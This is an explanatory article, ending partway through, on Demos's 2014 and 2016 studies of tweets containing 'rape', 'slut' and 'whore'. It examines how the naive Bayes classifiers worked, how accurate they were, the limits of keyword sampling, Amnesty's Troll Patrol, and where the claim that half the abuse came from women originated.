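# Demos's studies of misogynistic tweets and the Reclaim the Internet campaign

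## Who did the research and how their software sorted tweets

In 2014 and 2016 Demos, a London think tank that describes itself as cross-party, published two studies of abusive language on Twitter, focusing on the words "rape", "slut" and "whore". Both tried to count abusive tweets separately from other uses of those words, such as joking, quoting and sharing news. The second study featured at the House of Commons launch of Reclaim the Internet, a cross-party campaign led by the MP Yvette Cooper. The press mostly repeated one finding from that study, that about half the abusive tweets came from women. Researchers trained computer programs on small sets of examples to do the counting, so what the figures mean depends a good deal on how those programs worked.

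Abuse of women on Twitter became a public issue in Britain in the summer before the first Demos study. The Bank of England planned to replace Elizabeth Fry with Winston Churchill on the five-pound note, which would have left no woman except the Queen on any banknote. The journalist Caroline Criado-Perez petitioned against the plan and won on 24 July 2013. She then received threats of rape and murder, by her account about fifty an hour at one point. Hardaker and McGlashan (2016) later studied the episode in *Real men don’t hate women*, using 76,275 tweets from July to September 2013. In January 2014, while researchers were collecting tweets for the first Demos study, a court jailed a man and a woman for messages they had sent her.

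Those researchers worked at the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media (CASM), which Demos runs with the University of Sussex. The Demos members were policy researchers, including Jamie Bartlett and Carl Miller. The software came from the Sussex computer scientists Simon Wibberley, Jeremy Reffin and David Weir. Wibberley also co-wrote the 2014 report, and the University of Sussex's *What's on WhatsApp* names Weir as a co-founder of CASM. Weir and Bartlett led a research-council project on the tools from April 2013 to September 2014. In NCRM's *Towards a social media science*, they complained that existing work offered little more than "raw, descriptive enumeration" of tweets "drawn from samples of convenience".

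### From a search term to a category

The Sussex team's tool, Method51, grew out of DUALIST, a free program that Settles (2011) introduced in *Closing the Loop*. Both programs let people with no background in machine learning build a classifier, a program that learns from examples people have labelled and then assigns each tweet to one of several categories. Wibberley, Reffin and Weir (2014) report in *Method51 for Mining Insight from Social Media Datasets* that training a classifier takes minutes. That speed made it practical to build a new one for every question and discard it afterwards.

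An analysis starts with a keyword query to Twitter, which analysts deliberately keep broad to avoid missing relevant tweets, so it also returns many irrelevant ones. Kober and Weir (2015), in *Optimising Agile Social Media Analysis*, give the example of a political scientist who wants reactions to a speech by David Cameron, searches for "Cameron", and gets tweets about Cameron Diaz. Her first classifier removes the irrelevant tweets. While labelling examples for it, she notices that people are talking about Cameron's personality, his tax policy and the EU referendum, so she builds a second classifier to sort the remaining tweets into those three topics, and then three more, one for each topic, to sort the tweets by sentiment.

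Errors accumulate when classifiers are chained like this, because each one works only on the tweets the previous one kept. If three classifiers in a row each keep 80% of the tweets they should, and their mistakes are unrelated, only about half of the tweets that should be kept remain at the end.

In the Cameron example, the categories come from reading the tweets. The Sussex team adopted this practice after fixing the categories in advance had failed in a study of European attitudes to the EU during the euro crisis. That study collected tweets on six topics in three languages, which gave 18 streams. The team put every stream through the same three layers of sorting, which determined whether a tweet was relevant, whether it expressed an attitude, and whether that attitude was positive or negative. The data did not fit these categories. For instance, when the British prime minister gave a speech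 sceptical of the EU, many people praised it, and their positive tweets showed negative feeling towards the EU.

After that, the team told analysts to read the tweets first and draw the categories from what they found, an approach the team called "Patterns of Use". They tried it on tweets about Father's Day to find people who might welcome an advertisement for gifts. They expected marketing, chat and requests for gift ideas, but also found that 10% of the tweets came from people who were sad or angry about absent or dead fathers, whom advertisers should avoid. Wibberley and colleagues found such unexpected groups with what they called the "Russian Doll" method, which meant building a classifier for the most common kind of tweet, removing those tweets, and looking at what remained.

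Categories that come from reading real tweets will probably suit the data better than ones chosen beforehand. But what counts as "abusive" then depends on the judgement of whoever read the tweets, and a second team could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

### How the classifier decides

DUALIST and Method51 both used naive Bayes, one of the oldest and simplest methods of sorting text. For a tweet made up of the words w₁, w₂ and so on, the program picks the category c according to this rule:

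c = argmax P(c) ∏ P(wᵢ | c)

P(c) is the share of tweets in category c, and P(wᵢ | c) is the probability that a word drawn from tweets in that category is wᵢ. The program multiplies these numbers for each category and chooses the category with the largest product ("argmax").

Suppose an analyst has collected tweets containing "slut" and wants to sort them into abusive and other. The numbers here are invented.

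| | Abusive | Other |
|---|---|---|
| P(c) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| P("you" \| c) | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| P("stupid" \| c) | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| P("slut" \| c) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| P("lol" \| c) | 0.004 | 0.012 |

For the tweet "you stupid slut", the product for "abusive" is 0.2 × 0.06 × 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0000192. For "other", it is 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.002 × 0.08 = 0.00000256. The first product is 7.5 times the second, so the program files the tweet as abusive, with a probability of 7.5 in 8.5, or about 88%. Adding "lol" to the tweet cuts the ratio to 2.5 and the probability to about 71%.

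The word "slut" made no difference to either result. Every tweet in the collection contains it, so it is about equally common in both categories, and the software could only sort the tweets by the neighbouring words.

The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as if it occurred independently of the others. It also ignores word order. The consoling "You are not a slut, he is an idiot" and the abusive "You are a slut, he is not an idiot" contain the same words, so they get the same score whatever probabilities the program has learned.

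Tweets that quote abuse cause a similar problem. Suppose a woman tweets that a man on the bus called her a stupid slut. On the numbers above, the words "stupid" and "slut" alone put the odds that her tweet is abusive at 2.5 to 1. Words such as "called" and "me" may lower those odds, but only if the analyst has labelled enough tweets like hers.

Some jokes are easier to identify because the writer more or less labels them. Saxena, in *The surprising faces behind misogynistic tweets in the U.K.*, reproduces a tweet that Demos gave as an example of casual use: "That was my famous rape face :) LOL Joke." Irony is harder to identify because an ironic tweet often uses the same words as a sincere one.

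An obvious remedy is to count pairs of words as well as single ones, so that the program can use "not a" as a clue. Kober and Weir tried pairs and triples on 24 Twitter collections from real studies. To their surprise, this improved results on some collections and worsened them on others. They suspected that Twitter users already write phrases as hashtags, such as "#CameronMustGo", which the program counts as one word.

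### One round of training

The program calculates the probabilities in such a table using labels the analyst provides. DUALIST's screen shows a few tweets on one side and, on the other, a column of candidate words for each category. The analyst assigns the tweets to categories and clicks on words that strongly suggest a category, or types in her own. In tests with five members of his research group, Settles found that labelling a word took an average of 3.2 seconds, compared with 10.8 seconds for a document. When the analyst assigns a word to a category, the program adds 50 imaginary occurrences of that word to the category's count.

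The program does not pick the tweets at random. It ranks the unlabelled ones by entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −∑ P(c | tweet) log P(c | tweet)

With two categories, entropy is highest when the odds are even, so analysts are given "You stupid slut lol", at 71%, to label before "you stupid slut", at 88%. Researchers call this active learning, and its main benefit is that analysts don't waste time on easy cases. In *Language Technology for Agile Social Media Science*, Wibberley, Reffin and Weir (2013) saw a second benefit in analysts meeting the borderline tweets early and having to decide how to treat them. For example, analysts may have to decide whether sharing a link to an opinion piece without comment counts as expressing an opinion.

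Alex Krasodomski, a CASM researcher, said in *How CASM is exploring new tools for Twitter analysis* that the software flags tweets it cannot classify, for example because of sarcasm, and that researchers then categorise them. This is true of sarcastic tweets with mixed vocabulary, but a sarcastic tweet whose words all suggest the same category gets a confident score and may never reach a researcher.

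Once the analyst has submitted her labels, the program refits the model using expectation-maximisation, a two-step technique that also draws on the unlabelled tweets. First, a rough model, which in DUALIST uses only the labelled words, gives every unlabelled tweet a probability for each category. Then the program recounts all the words, treating those probabilities as fractional labels and giving each unlabelled tweet a tenth of the weight of a labelled one. If a tweet has an 88% probability of being abusive, each occurrence of a word in it adds 0.088 to that word's abusive count and 0.012 to its count in the other category. Textbook versions repeat both steps until the numbers stabilise, but DUALIST stops after one pass because Settles found that further passes took time and rarely improved accuracy.

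Even at a tenth of the weight, the program's guesses far outweigh the human judgements when there are thousands of unlabelled tweets for each labelled one. One Sussex collection, on immigration, had 210 labelled tweets and 425,425 unlabelled, so the guesses outweighed the judgements by about 200 to 1. Kober and Weir saw this as a flaw and tried scaling the weight to the size of the collection, along with several other changes. DUALIST's standard settings performed best on only two of their 26 datasets.

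### Testing against human labels

To test a classifier, analysts label a random sample of tweets by hand, called the gold standard, and keep it out of the training. The sample has to be random because active learning picks training tweets that are hard to classify, and a score on those would be a poor measure of how well the classifier sorts ordinary tweets.

Imagine a gold standard of 300 tweets, of which human readers judged 60 abusive (invented figures again).

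| | Humans: abusive | Humans: not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: abusive | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Classifier: not abusive | 20 | 230 | 250 |
| Total | 60 | 240 | 300 |

Precision is the share of flagged tweets that really are abusive, here 40 of 50, or 0.80. Recall is the share of truly abusive tweets that the classifier flags, 40 of 60, or 0.67. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

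F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

Accuracy, the share of all tweets sorted correctly, is 270 of 300, or 90%. That figure makes the program look better than it is because one category is rare, so even a program that never flagged anything would get 80%.

Precision and recall matter separately when a study's result is a count. The imaginary classifier reports 50 abusive tweets when there are 60, because it misses 20 and wrongly flags 10. A reader who knows its precision (0.80) and recall (0.67) can correct the count, since 50 × 0.80 / 0.67 is about 60. An F1 score alone does not allow this, because a classifier that flags too many tweets can have the same score as one that flags too few.

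Recall here also covers only the tweets that the keyword query collected, so it does not account for abuse that uses none of the keywords. Wibberley and colleagues noted in 2013 that recall over the whole of Twitter is very hard to estimate, because nobody knows how many relevant tweets there are outside the sample.

The gold standard is a set of analysts' opinions. Method51 could help by showing analysts how often they agreed with one another and which tweets they disagreed on. But Kober and Weir described the usual practice as short labelling sessions by a single analyst, and warned that the labels could contain considerable noise.

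### The tool's record on other subjects

In the EU study, F1 scores varied between streams, from 0.5 to 0.9 for relevance classifiers, 0.3 to 0.9 for those that detected whether a tweet expressed an attitude, and 0.1 to 0.8 for sentiment classifiers. A classifier that scores 0.1 is too unreliable to use. The classifiers tended to do worse when they had to identify what a writer meant rather than what a tweet was about, as they must to tell abuse from banter.

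Reading tweets first brought better results, though not uniformly. In the Father's Day study, the classifier for sad or distressed tweets, the team's most valuable discovery, had an F1 score of 0.564. In another study, the team sorted reactions to the inquest verdict on Mark Duggan, a young black man whom police had shot in London. The F1 scores were 0.842 for tweets calling the verdict unjust, 0.737 for warnings of riots, 0.636 for tweets siding with the police, which made up 58% of the total, and 0.451 for neutral tweets. Wibberley and colleagues called the performance good in both studies, which seems generous for the weaker categories.

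They still concluded, sensibly, that a result depends on the question, on whether the data contain an answer to it, and on whether the technology can recognise that answer in the form it takes. If the technology can't, the researcher should change the question. The year before, they had warned that an analysis had little value if it relied on distinctions too fine for the software to make reliably.

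By 2016 CASM was using a program called Method52, but little has been published about how it differed from Method51. The Sussex team had released Method51 under an open-source licence, whereas NDTV (2016) described Method52 as proprietary. The fullest account is in *Signal and Noise* (Krasodomski-Jones, 2017), a Demos report on tweets to and from MPs. It describes classifiers that use pairs of words as well as single words, and built-in tools for estimating a user's gender and location. Krasodomski-Jones wrote only that the learning algorithm looks for statistical correlations between language and categories, and he referred readers to the annex of *Vox Digitas*, the 2014 report on the EU study. That suggests the learning method was similar, but doesn't establish whether Method52 still used naive Bayes.

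The MPs report is the closest comparison to the misogyny work because one of its classifiers was built to detect abuse. Analysts first kept only tweets containing words from a long list of offensive and threatening terms, which left 478,000, then trained the classifier to separate abuse from the rest. They counted insults with added expletives, commands such as "shut up" and derogatory words aimed at "you" as abuse, but not forceful disagreement. This classifier was 87% accurate. Another, which sorted tweets into support, criticism and neither, was 66% accurate, almost the same as the 65.9% that Settles reported for DUALIST on a similar three-way task in 2011. The human judges in Settles's test agreed with one another only 77.4% of the time, so part of the difficulty lies in the tweets themselves. Krasodomski-Jones similarly said that a group of people would not agree on which tweets were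 abusive.

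## What the 2014 and 2016 studies collected and found

### The first study, winter 2013–14

For the 2014 study, *Misogyny on Twitter*, Bartlett, Norrie and colleagues made two collections of tweets, only from British accounts. One held about 100,000 tweets containing "rape", from 26 December 2013 to 9 February 2014. The other held about 85,000 tweets containing "slut" and 48,000 containing "whore". Trusted Reviews' *Who is really abusing women on Twitter* dates the "slut" and "whore" tweets to between 9 January and 4 February and puts their number at about 131,000, slightly less than the sum for the two words, probably because some tweets contained both.

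The table shows the results alongside those of an earlier one-day pilot, which Miller described in the January 2014 column *This Is Your Brain Online*.

| | "Rape", pilot | "Rape", 2014 study | "Slut" and "whore", 2014 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 30,000 | about 100,000 | about 131,000 |
| Period | one day | 46 days | 27 days |
| Accounts | worldwide | British | British |
| News, activism or other inoffensive use | about 40% | 40% | about 10% |
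| Casual or metaphorical | just under 30% | 29% | 35% |
| Misogynistic remark | counted with threats | no separate figure | 18% |
| Threat or insult | 12% | 12% | 20% |
| Remainder | about 20% | 19% | 17% |

The report used "misogynistic" in a narrow sense, as its examples in *Women as likely as men to tweet misogynist abuse* (Dugan, 2014) show. "Reply to my texts you slut LOL" was classed as casual. A tweet complaining about women who take photos "lookin like a slut" and then object to the comments was classed as misogynistic. A message whose sender promised to come to the recipient's flat and cut her head off was classed as threatening, so it counted towards the 20% of tweets in that group, not the 18% classed as misogynistic. Saxena and Trusted Reviews both gave 18% as the misogynistic share and left out the 20%. The percentages suggest that the two groups don't overlap. If so, they total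 38%, or about 50,000 tweets in just under four weeks.

Press and Demos accounts also differ on what the 12% for "rape" covers. Demos wrote in its summary that more than one in ten of the tweets "appeared to be threatening in nature", while Dugan wrote that more than one in ten "were threats". Miller described the same category in the pilot as tweets that used the word in a threat, an insult, or a very sexist or misogynist comment, and said it was hard to tell out of context how serious they were. By his description, 12,000 is an upper limit on the number of rape threats in the British collection, and the real number could be far lower.

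The pilot's percentages are nearly the same as the study's, even though the pilot covered a single day worldwide and the study covered six and a half weeks in Britain. Perhaps people used the word in much the same way everywhere, but the pilot is weak independent confirmation because the same research centre ran both and probably used the same categories. The two may also share tweets. Miller's example of casual use, a joke about "the famous rape face", differs by only a few words from the one in the 2014 report, and somebody may have reworded one tweet to protect its author. Miller also called his method imperfect, because his team "dip-sampled" the 30,000 tweets, meaning that it pulled out a smaller set and hoped it was representative.

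### The second study, spring 2016

In 2016 CASM dropped "rape" and collected tweets containing "slut" or "whore" from 23 April to 15 May, this time from anywhere in the world. More than half of the 1.46 million tweets were advertisements for pornography, and removing them left 650,000 tweets from 450,000 accounts. CASM's classifiers labelled 33% of these as aggressive, 9% as people describing themselves, and 58% as other uses, such as conversation and commentary. The roughly 213,000 aggressive tweets went to about 80,000 people.

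The aggressive share depends heavily on whether advertisements are counted. Aggressive tweets made up 33% of what remained after analysts removed the advertisements, but only 15% of what CASM first collected. Leaving the advertisements out is the right choice for a study of how people talk to one another, but the figure of "a third of tweets containing these words" applies only to the collection without them.

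Most journalists wrote about the study before they could have read a report on it. In the blog post *More on The Demos Misogyny Study And The Gender Of The Sender*, Echidne (2016) recounts that Demos told her on 25 May that no written report existed. The report that appeared soon afterwards mentions the parliamentary launch on 26 May in the past tense. The lack of a report may explain some of the errors in the press. TechCrunch reported that British users had sent all 1.5 million tweets, and The Daily Wire's *Twitter Is Rife With 'Misogyny'* repeated the error. Splinter's *A new study claims that women are responsible for 50% of Twitter's misogyny* said the research followed 80,000 chosen users to see what other people sent them, but the 80,000 were the users who had received an aggressive tweet. Saxena reported 6,500 aggressive tweets in the UK, but that was the number of people who received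 them.

The World Economic Forum's *This research reveals the full extent of online misogyny* (2016) correctly separates the UK and international figures. Within the UK, 10,000 aggressive tweets went to 6,500 people. The international total was more than 200,000 tweets to 80,000 people. The British tweets were about 5% of the total, so the collection cannot have been entirely British. The 2014 study also suggests this, since it found about 4,900 tweets a day with the two words from British accounts, whereas the 2016 collection averaged about 63,000 a day.

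Even the 10,000 figure is less certain than it looks, because few Twitter users reveal where they are. Sociology Lens' *Investigating misogyny on Twitter* cites a sample of 19.6 million tweets of which only 0.7% carried reliable location data. Any national count therefore depends on inferring the location of nearly all the rest.

In Britain in 2014, about 26,000 tweets with "slut" or "whore" were threats or insults, or roughly 970 a day. In 2016 the figure was about 435 a day. This is not good evidence that abuse fell by half, because the 2014 figure covers tweets sent from British accounts, while the 2016 figure seems to cover tweets received by people in Britain. The categories also changed. Sneers at women in general had their own category in 2014, but they might or might not have counted as aggressive in 2016.

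### What two words can find

Miller's column opens with "I will find you :-)", a tweet that John Nimmo sent to Criado-Perez. Nimmo was one of the two people jailed in January 2014 for messages to her. The tweet contains none of the three words the first Demos study searched for, so that search would have missed it. The second study would also have missed any rape threat that didn't include "slut" or "whore".

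Critics made this point as soon as the 2016 figures came out. Salon's *People love tweeting "slut"* (2016) objected that the researchers had not counted misogyny that contained no slurs, and had also left out "bitch", "cunt" and "bimbo". A Twitter user told Splinter that counting two insults treats misogyny as name-calling, when the women she knew had faced death threats and had their hidden identities published. ITPro's *Study shows snapshot of misogynistic abuse on Twitter* included a milder version of the same caveat.

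Later research supports the critics. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) examines attacks on the actress Amber Heard after she accused Johnny Depp of domestic violence, and sorts them into eleven explicit and implicit kinds. It found that Google's Perspective API, a standard tool for scoring toxic language, missed a large part of the misogyny, especially in attacks without expletives. *Divided by discipline* (Dutta, Banducci and Camargo, 2024), a review of 45 computational studies, describes a Danish project in which the most common form of misogyny was "neosexism", resentment of women from people who profess to believe in equality and who seldom need words like "whore" to express it.

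A longer list of search words would have found more tweets and caught more abuse, but it would also have brought in more harmless uses, making the researchers rely more on the classifier to remove them. Felmlee, Rodis and Zhang (2019), in *Sexist Slurs*, searched for gendered insults including "bitch" and "cunt" as well as Demos's two words, and found over 2.9 million tweets in one week, an average of 419,000 a day. That is more than six times the daily rate of the 2016 Demos collection, even when the pornographic tweets in the Demos collection are counted. The comparison is rough because the studies took place at different times and filtered their tweets differently. In October 2016 The Independent reported on a study by the monitoring company Brandwatch that found three million insulting posts among 19 million tweets, and pointed out that its list included words such as "bitch" that have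 passed into common speech.

The 2014 study could not show which words dominate misogynistic abuse on Twitter, because Bartlett and colleagues chose their three words, "rape", "slut" and "whore", before they collected any tweets. They could compare those words with one another, and they found more threats and insults with "slut" and "whore" than with "rape". They could not compare them with "bitch", because they had no tweets that contained "bitch" and none of the three. The World Economic Forum nevertheless reported that Demos's earlier research had found that "slut" and "whore" "dominate misogynistic language on Twitter", and that the 2016 study built on this. Splinter also traced the 2016 study's choice of words to the 2014 research. To find the dominant words, a researcher would have to collect abusive tweets by some other means, such as sampling the messages that particular women receive,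 and then count the words in them.

Researchers were still using the same words in 2020, when the Queensland University of Technology (QUT 2020) announced a system for detecting misogynistic tweets. Its developers had filtered a million tweets for "whore", "slut" and "rape". Dutta and colleagues note that one of the developers, Md Abul Bashar, had acknowledged in earlier work that misogynistic tweets would not necessarily contain such slurs.

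### What three weeks can find

On 11 January 2014, the third day of a 27-day collection, an argument on the television programme *Celebrity Big Brother* caused a spike in tweets containing "slut" and "whore". Demos treated such spikes as a finding. They tended to follow television programmes and similar events rather than news coverage of rape. They are also a problem for the percentages, because if an argument on one programme can shift the totals, the 20% and the 18% partly reflect what was on television that month.

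Demos acknowledged the same risk in its 2016 report, naming events in popular culture that might have affected the results. The World Economic Forum's list of the people who received the most abuse is consistent with that risk. It consists of the rapper Azealia Banks, the newspaper columnist Katie Hopkins, an online gamer called Lea, and Hillary Clinton, who was then running for the Democratic presidential nomination. A different three weeks would probably have produced different names, and perhaps a different mix of abuse, fandom and commentary.

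Echidne proposed sampling one day in each of the previous twelve months, which is an easy and sensible fix. It would give twelve days of tweets instead of 23, but 1.46 million tweets was far more than the study needed, and no single controversy could affect more than one of the twelve days. However, researchers who collect old tweets will miss those that have since disappeared, which probably include some of the worst.

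Demos acknowledged the 2016 study's limits. Alex Krasodomski-Jones called it a "bird's eye snapshot" of something personal and often traumatic. He said CASM had focused on Twitter because the company was more generous with its data than others, and that misogyny was common across social media. His colleague Josh Smith told Saxena that it was "by no way an exhaustive study". That is a fair reply to complaints that the study left things out, but the claim that two words dominate would need a study much closer to exhaustive.

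### Tweets sent and abuse received

In the 2016 study, 6,500 British people received 10,000 aggressive tweets over three weeks, an average of 1.5 each. Since each person received at least one, only 3,500 tweets were repeat messages, so at most 3,500 people received more than one and at least 3,000 received exactly one. At the fifty threats an hour that Criado-Perez reported, one person would receive 10,000 in a little over eight days. The same total could therefore come from thousands of people getting one nasty message each or a few people getting thousands each, and most of what matters about abuse depends on which it is.

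A count of tweets also doesn't measure how bad each one is. Echidne contrasted a tweet calling someone a slut for disliking something with one whose sender describes wanting to commit sexual violence, though each would add one to the aggressive total.

Nor did the study establish that the recipients were women. Saxena reported that women received aggressive tweets 6.6 times a minute, which is what 200,000 tweets in 21 days works out at. But Smith told her that further research would have to find out who the victims were. Some of the 80,000 were presumably men, and some were presumably friends trading insults that the classifier took seriously. (The classifier's mistakes, and its guesses about who sent the tweets, need separate treatment.)

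In 2018, Amnesty International's *Troll Patrol* took the opposite approach and selected tweets by the women they mentioned, whatever words the tweets contained. It covered 778 women in Britain and the United States, 324 of them politicians and 454 journalists. The politicians included every woman in the UK Parliament and the US Congress. Amnesty sampled from the 14.5 million tweets that mentioned these women during 2017. More than 6,500 volunteers labelled 288,000 tweets, with several people reading each one, and three specialists labelled another sample of 1,000 as a check on the volunteers. Element AI, a software company, then extrapolated from a subset of these labels to the full 14.5 million.

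The volunteers used two categories. "Abusive" tweets broke Twitter's own rules, for example by threatening someone or repeating slurs. "Problematic" tweets were hurtful or hostile but didn't necessarily break the rules. Amnesty counted them because of the effect they can have in large numbers. Together, the two categories made up 7.1% of mentions, or 1.1 million tweets. For the politicians, 1.27% of mentions were abusive and 5.85% were problematic, so most of the 7.1% was tweets that Twitter might well have left up.

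Amnesty knew which women it was studying, so it could calculate how many abusive or problematic mentions they received on average. The politicians got 867,136, or about seven a day each, and the journalists got 225,766, or about ten a week each. A few women probably received far more than the rest. Amnesty could also compare groups, and found that Black women were 84% more likely than white women to be mentioned in abusive or problematic tweets. Demos could not make that comparison because it knew almost nothing about its 80,000 recipients.

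Amnesty downloaded the Troll Patrol tweets in March 2018, so it missed any that users had already deleted and any from accounts that Twitter had suspended by then. It concluded that the true scale of abuse was higher. The results apply to the 778 women studied, and Amnesty warned that they would likely differ for other professions, other countries or the wider population. The Demos search could pick up abuse of people who were not well known. Element AI also trained a program to recognise abuse automatically, and it flagged 2 in every 14 tweets as abusive, compared with the specialists' 1 in 14. The published figure of 7.1% is close to the specialists' rate.

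Amnesty's design is clearly better for measuring how much abuse women in public life face, while Demos's is better for studying how people on Twitter use the word "slut". Much of the confusion in 2016 came from treating evidence about the word's use as a measure of that abuse.

### What reviewers now recommend

Researchers still have no agreed definition of online misogyny. *Defining and Detecting Online Misogyny* (Mangurkar and Stuart, 2026) reviewed 21 papers and found that computer scientists define misogyny by features a program can detect, such as slurs and threats, while social scientists define it by what it does, which is to punish women who step outside their expected roles and drive them out of public life. *How do we study misogyny in the digital age* (Fontanella, Ignazzi and colleagues, 2024) also found little connection between the fields needed to understand the subject.

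The number of tweets counted as abusive depends heavily on the definition used. Dutta and colleagues describe a project that relabelled existing collections of tweets under a new codebook for sexism. Only about 60% of the tweets that earlier researchers had marked as sexist still qualified. A similar reduction would cut Demos's count of aggressive tweets from 213,000 to fewer than 130,000.

Mangurkar and Stuart want researchers from both disciplines to build a shared definition from a message's content, target, function and context. The 2016 study had good information about content, since every tweet contained one of two words. It recorded the target's account but not their sex or circumstances. The researchers could only guess at function from the neighbouring words, and they had almost no context, such as whether the sender knew the recipient or had written to them before. Programs can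 identify some of this information. One project reviewed by Dutta and colleagues distinguished between sexist tweets addressed to a woman, sexist remarks about women, and tweets reporting or condemning sexism. Function is harder to identify, and Mangurkar and Stuart concede that social scientists' definitions are difficult to apply quickly to huge numbers of messages.

Dutta and colleagues warn that programs trained on data collected by keyword rely too heavily on those keywords and do badly with short, ironic or subtle messages. They call for more varied data. Of the 45 studies they reviewed, 28 used Twitter and 36 used English, so Demos's choices were typical of the field. Mangurkar and Stuart add that a sample should include images, video and audio as well as text.

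Another option is to ask people. The Alan Turing Institute's *New policy briefing examines the amount of online abuse in the UK* (2019) recommends a yearly survey of a representative sample of the British public about their experience of online abuse, together with a platform for monitoring its prevalence in real time. A survey would cover private messages and every platform, and would come closer than any keyword search to what individual women receive, but it would depend on what respondents notice, remember and regard as abuse. In *How is gender-discriminatory content measured on social media*, Agueli, Sulla and colleagues (2026) looked for studies that had measured how much of this content young people see and found only eight. Researchers in one study had built their own tool for analysing the content, while the other seven studies relied on young people's own reports, informal coding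 or improvised scales.

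## How accurate the classifiers were, and whether half the abuse came from women

Demos published little about how often its text classifiers were right. The summary Demos issued with the 2014 study gives no accuracy score. Josh Smith told Saxena that the team had built three classifiers for the 2016 study and that testing one took about 300 hand-labelled tweets, but he didn't give her the test results.

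A sample of 300 tweets is enough to tell a good classifier from a useless one, but it leaves a wide margin of error. If 100 of the 300 were aggressive (roughly the proportion CASM reported) and the classifier caught 85 of them, its true recall could be from about 77% to 91%.

The scores may also have been too high. Kober and Weir explain that analysts using this kind of software get instant feedback from the test sample while they train a classifier, so they can quickly drop categories the program can't learn. But an analyst who keeps adjusting a classifier until it scores well has partly fitted it to those tweets, and it will probably do worse on the rest. Dale Lehman, who had read Demos's write-up, raised this problem in a comment on the statistician Andrew Gelman's *Note to journalists* (2016), which advised reporters to ignore any study without a written report, or to cover it with heavy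 scepticism. Lehman agreed in general but thought Demos a poor example, since by then it had described its methods in enough detail for him to find fault with them.

### Scores on the misogyny data

Kober and Weir provide the best evidence on the text classifiers. They tested variants of naive Bayes on 24 Twitter collections, two of which, called "misogyny" and "rape", apparently came from the 2014 study.

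| | "Misogyny" | "Rape" |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 2 | 3 |
| Labelled tweets | 215 | 746 |
| Unlabelled tweets | 119,078 | 108,044 |
| F1, baseline modelled on DUALIST | 0.888 | 0.785 |
| F1, improved method using labelled tweets only | 0.953 | 0.885 |
| F1, best result | 0.953 | 0.895 |

These are high scores for this kind of work. Of the 24 Twitter collections, only the one on immigration had a higher top score than "misogyny", and "rape" came third. On many of the others, no method reached 0.7.

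However, Kober and Weir used a "micro-averaged" F1 score, which adds up the mistakes in all categories before calculating precision and recall. When every tweet gets exactly one category, each mistake is a false alarm for one category and a miss for another, so precision and recall both equal accuracy. A score of 0.953 therefore means that the program sorted about 95% of the test tweets correctly, which is less impressive if most of them belonged to one category. Kober and Weir don't give the sizes of the categories or separate scores for each, so their results don't show how much abuse the program missed.

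The unlabelled tweets helped little. On "misogyny", a classifier trained only on the 215 labelled tweets matched the best of the methods that also used the 119,078 unlabelled ones. The baseline, which also used unlabelled tweets, did worse than the classifier trained without them. Other changes, such as counting a repeated word only once, explain part of that gap, but it fits the suspicion that the program's own guesses were outweighing the analyst's judgements.

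These scores may not accurately describe the classifiers Demos used. Kober and Weir left out active learning and the labelling of individual words, both of which may have helped the original analysts. A single analyst produced the test labels in short sessions, so a high score shows agreement with that person, not necessarily with others. Kober and Weir also don't say which step in the chain of classifiers each collection represents. The "misogyny" collection is about nine-tenths the size of the 131,000 tweets with "slut" or "whore", which would fit a step after an earlier classifier had removed some harmless tweets, but that is a guess. In any case, a classifier with two categories can't have produced the whole 2014 breakdown into casual, misogynistic, threatening and other uses.

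### How mistakes change a total

A classifier's mistakes would not matter much to a count if the abusive tweets it missed always balanced the harmless ones it flagged. Usually they don't. The share of tweets that a classifier flags depends on its recall and on its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless tweets it wrongly flags:

flagged share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

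Rearranging this gives a way to correct the total:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In 2016 CASM's classifier flagged 33% of 650,000 tweets as aggressive. If, for illustration, it caught 85% of the aggressive tweets and wrongly flagged 15% of the others, the true share would be (0.33 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15), or about 26%. There would then be about 167,000 aggressive tweets instead of 213,000, and about a third of the flagged tweets would not be aggressive.

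A more cautious classifier would undercount aggressive tweets instead. If it caught 70% of them and wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest, the true share would be 43%, or 280,000 tweets. Both sets of rates are plausible for a classifier of this type, so the 213,000 could be tens of thousands too high or too low, and nobody can tell which without knowing the classifier's recall and false-positive rate.

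Amnesty International published enough data to correct the count from a classifier it used in 2017. Its *Methodology* covers 900,223 tweets sent to women MPs between 1 January and 8 June, of which the classifier flagged 25,688, or 2.85%, as abusive. Precision was about 64%, so only about 16,440 of the flagged tweets were abusive. Recall was about 44%, so the classifier missed more than half of the abusive tweets, and Amnesty estimated the total at 37,364. Its publication used the uncorrected 25,688, which is about 31% below that estimate.

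This classifier wrongly flagged only about 1% of the harmless tweets, but harmless tweets were so common that they made up over a third of everything it flagged. Demos had an easier task in this respect because it collected tweets by searching for insults, so a much larger share of them were abusive.

### What newer programs can and can't fix

The QUT team's 2020 system for tweets containing "whore", "slut" or "rape" was 75% accurate, according to Research Career's *Misogyny spotted in Twitter noise*. Its developers had sorted about 5,000 tweets by context and intent, compared with the 215 in Kober and Weir's "misogyny" collection. They used a neural network that processes words in sequence, and it learned to recognise "go back to the kitchen" as misogynistic though the phrase contains no insult. Its 75% isn't necessarily worse than Kober and Weir's 95%, because the tweets were different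 and the balance between categories probably was too.

With today's large language models, an analyst can write a definition of abuse, add instructions for quotations and jokes, and have a model apply them to every tweet without training a new classifier. These models also take account of word order, so they can distinguish a consoling "you are not a slut" from an insult that uses nearly the same words. Someone still has to choose the definition and test the model's labels against human ones. Even a better model can't detect that two friends habitually call each other sluts if it sees only a single tweet with no sign of the friendship.

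### Where "half" came from

CASM estimated the senders' gender with a separate classifier, which sorted accounts into men, women and institutions using their names and self-descriptions. In the 2014 study, accounts with male names used the search words 116,530 times and accounts with female names 94,546 times, or 45% of the total. Demos concluded that women were "almost as likely as men" to use "slut" and "whore". But the two counts add up to about 211,000, far more than the 131,000 tweets with those two words, so they probably include tweets containing "rape". They also seem to cover every kind of use, including jokes and news, so they don't show who sent the abuse.

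The 2016 study did apply the gender classifier to abuse. The blogger J. Goodrich, writing as Echidne, reported from Demos's write-up that 48% of the 213,000 aggressive tweets came from men, 42% from women and 10% from institutions, though other figures soon circulated.

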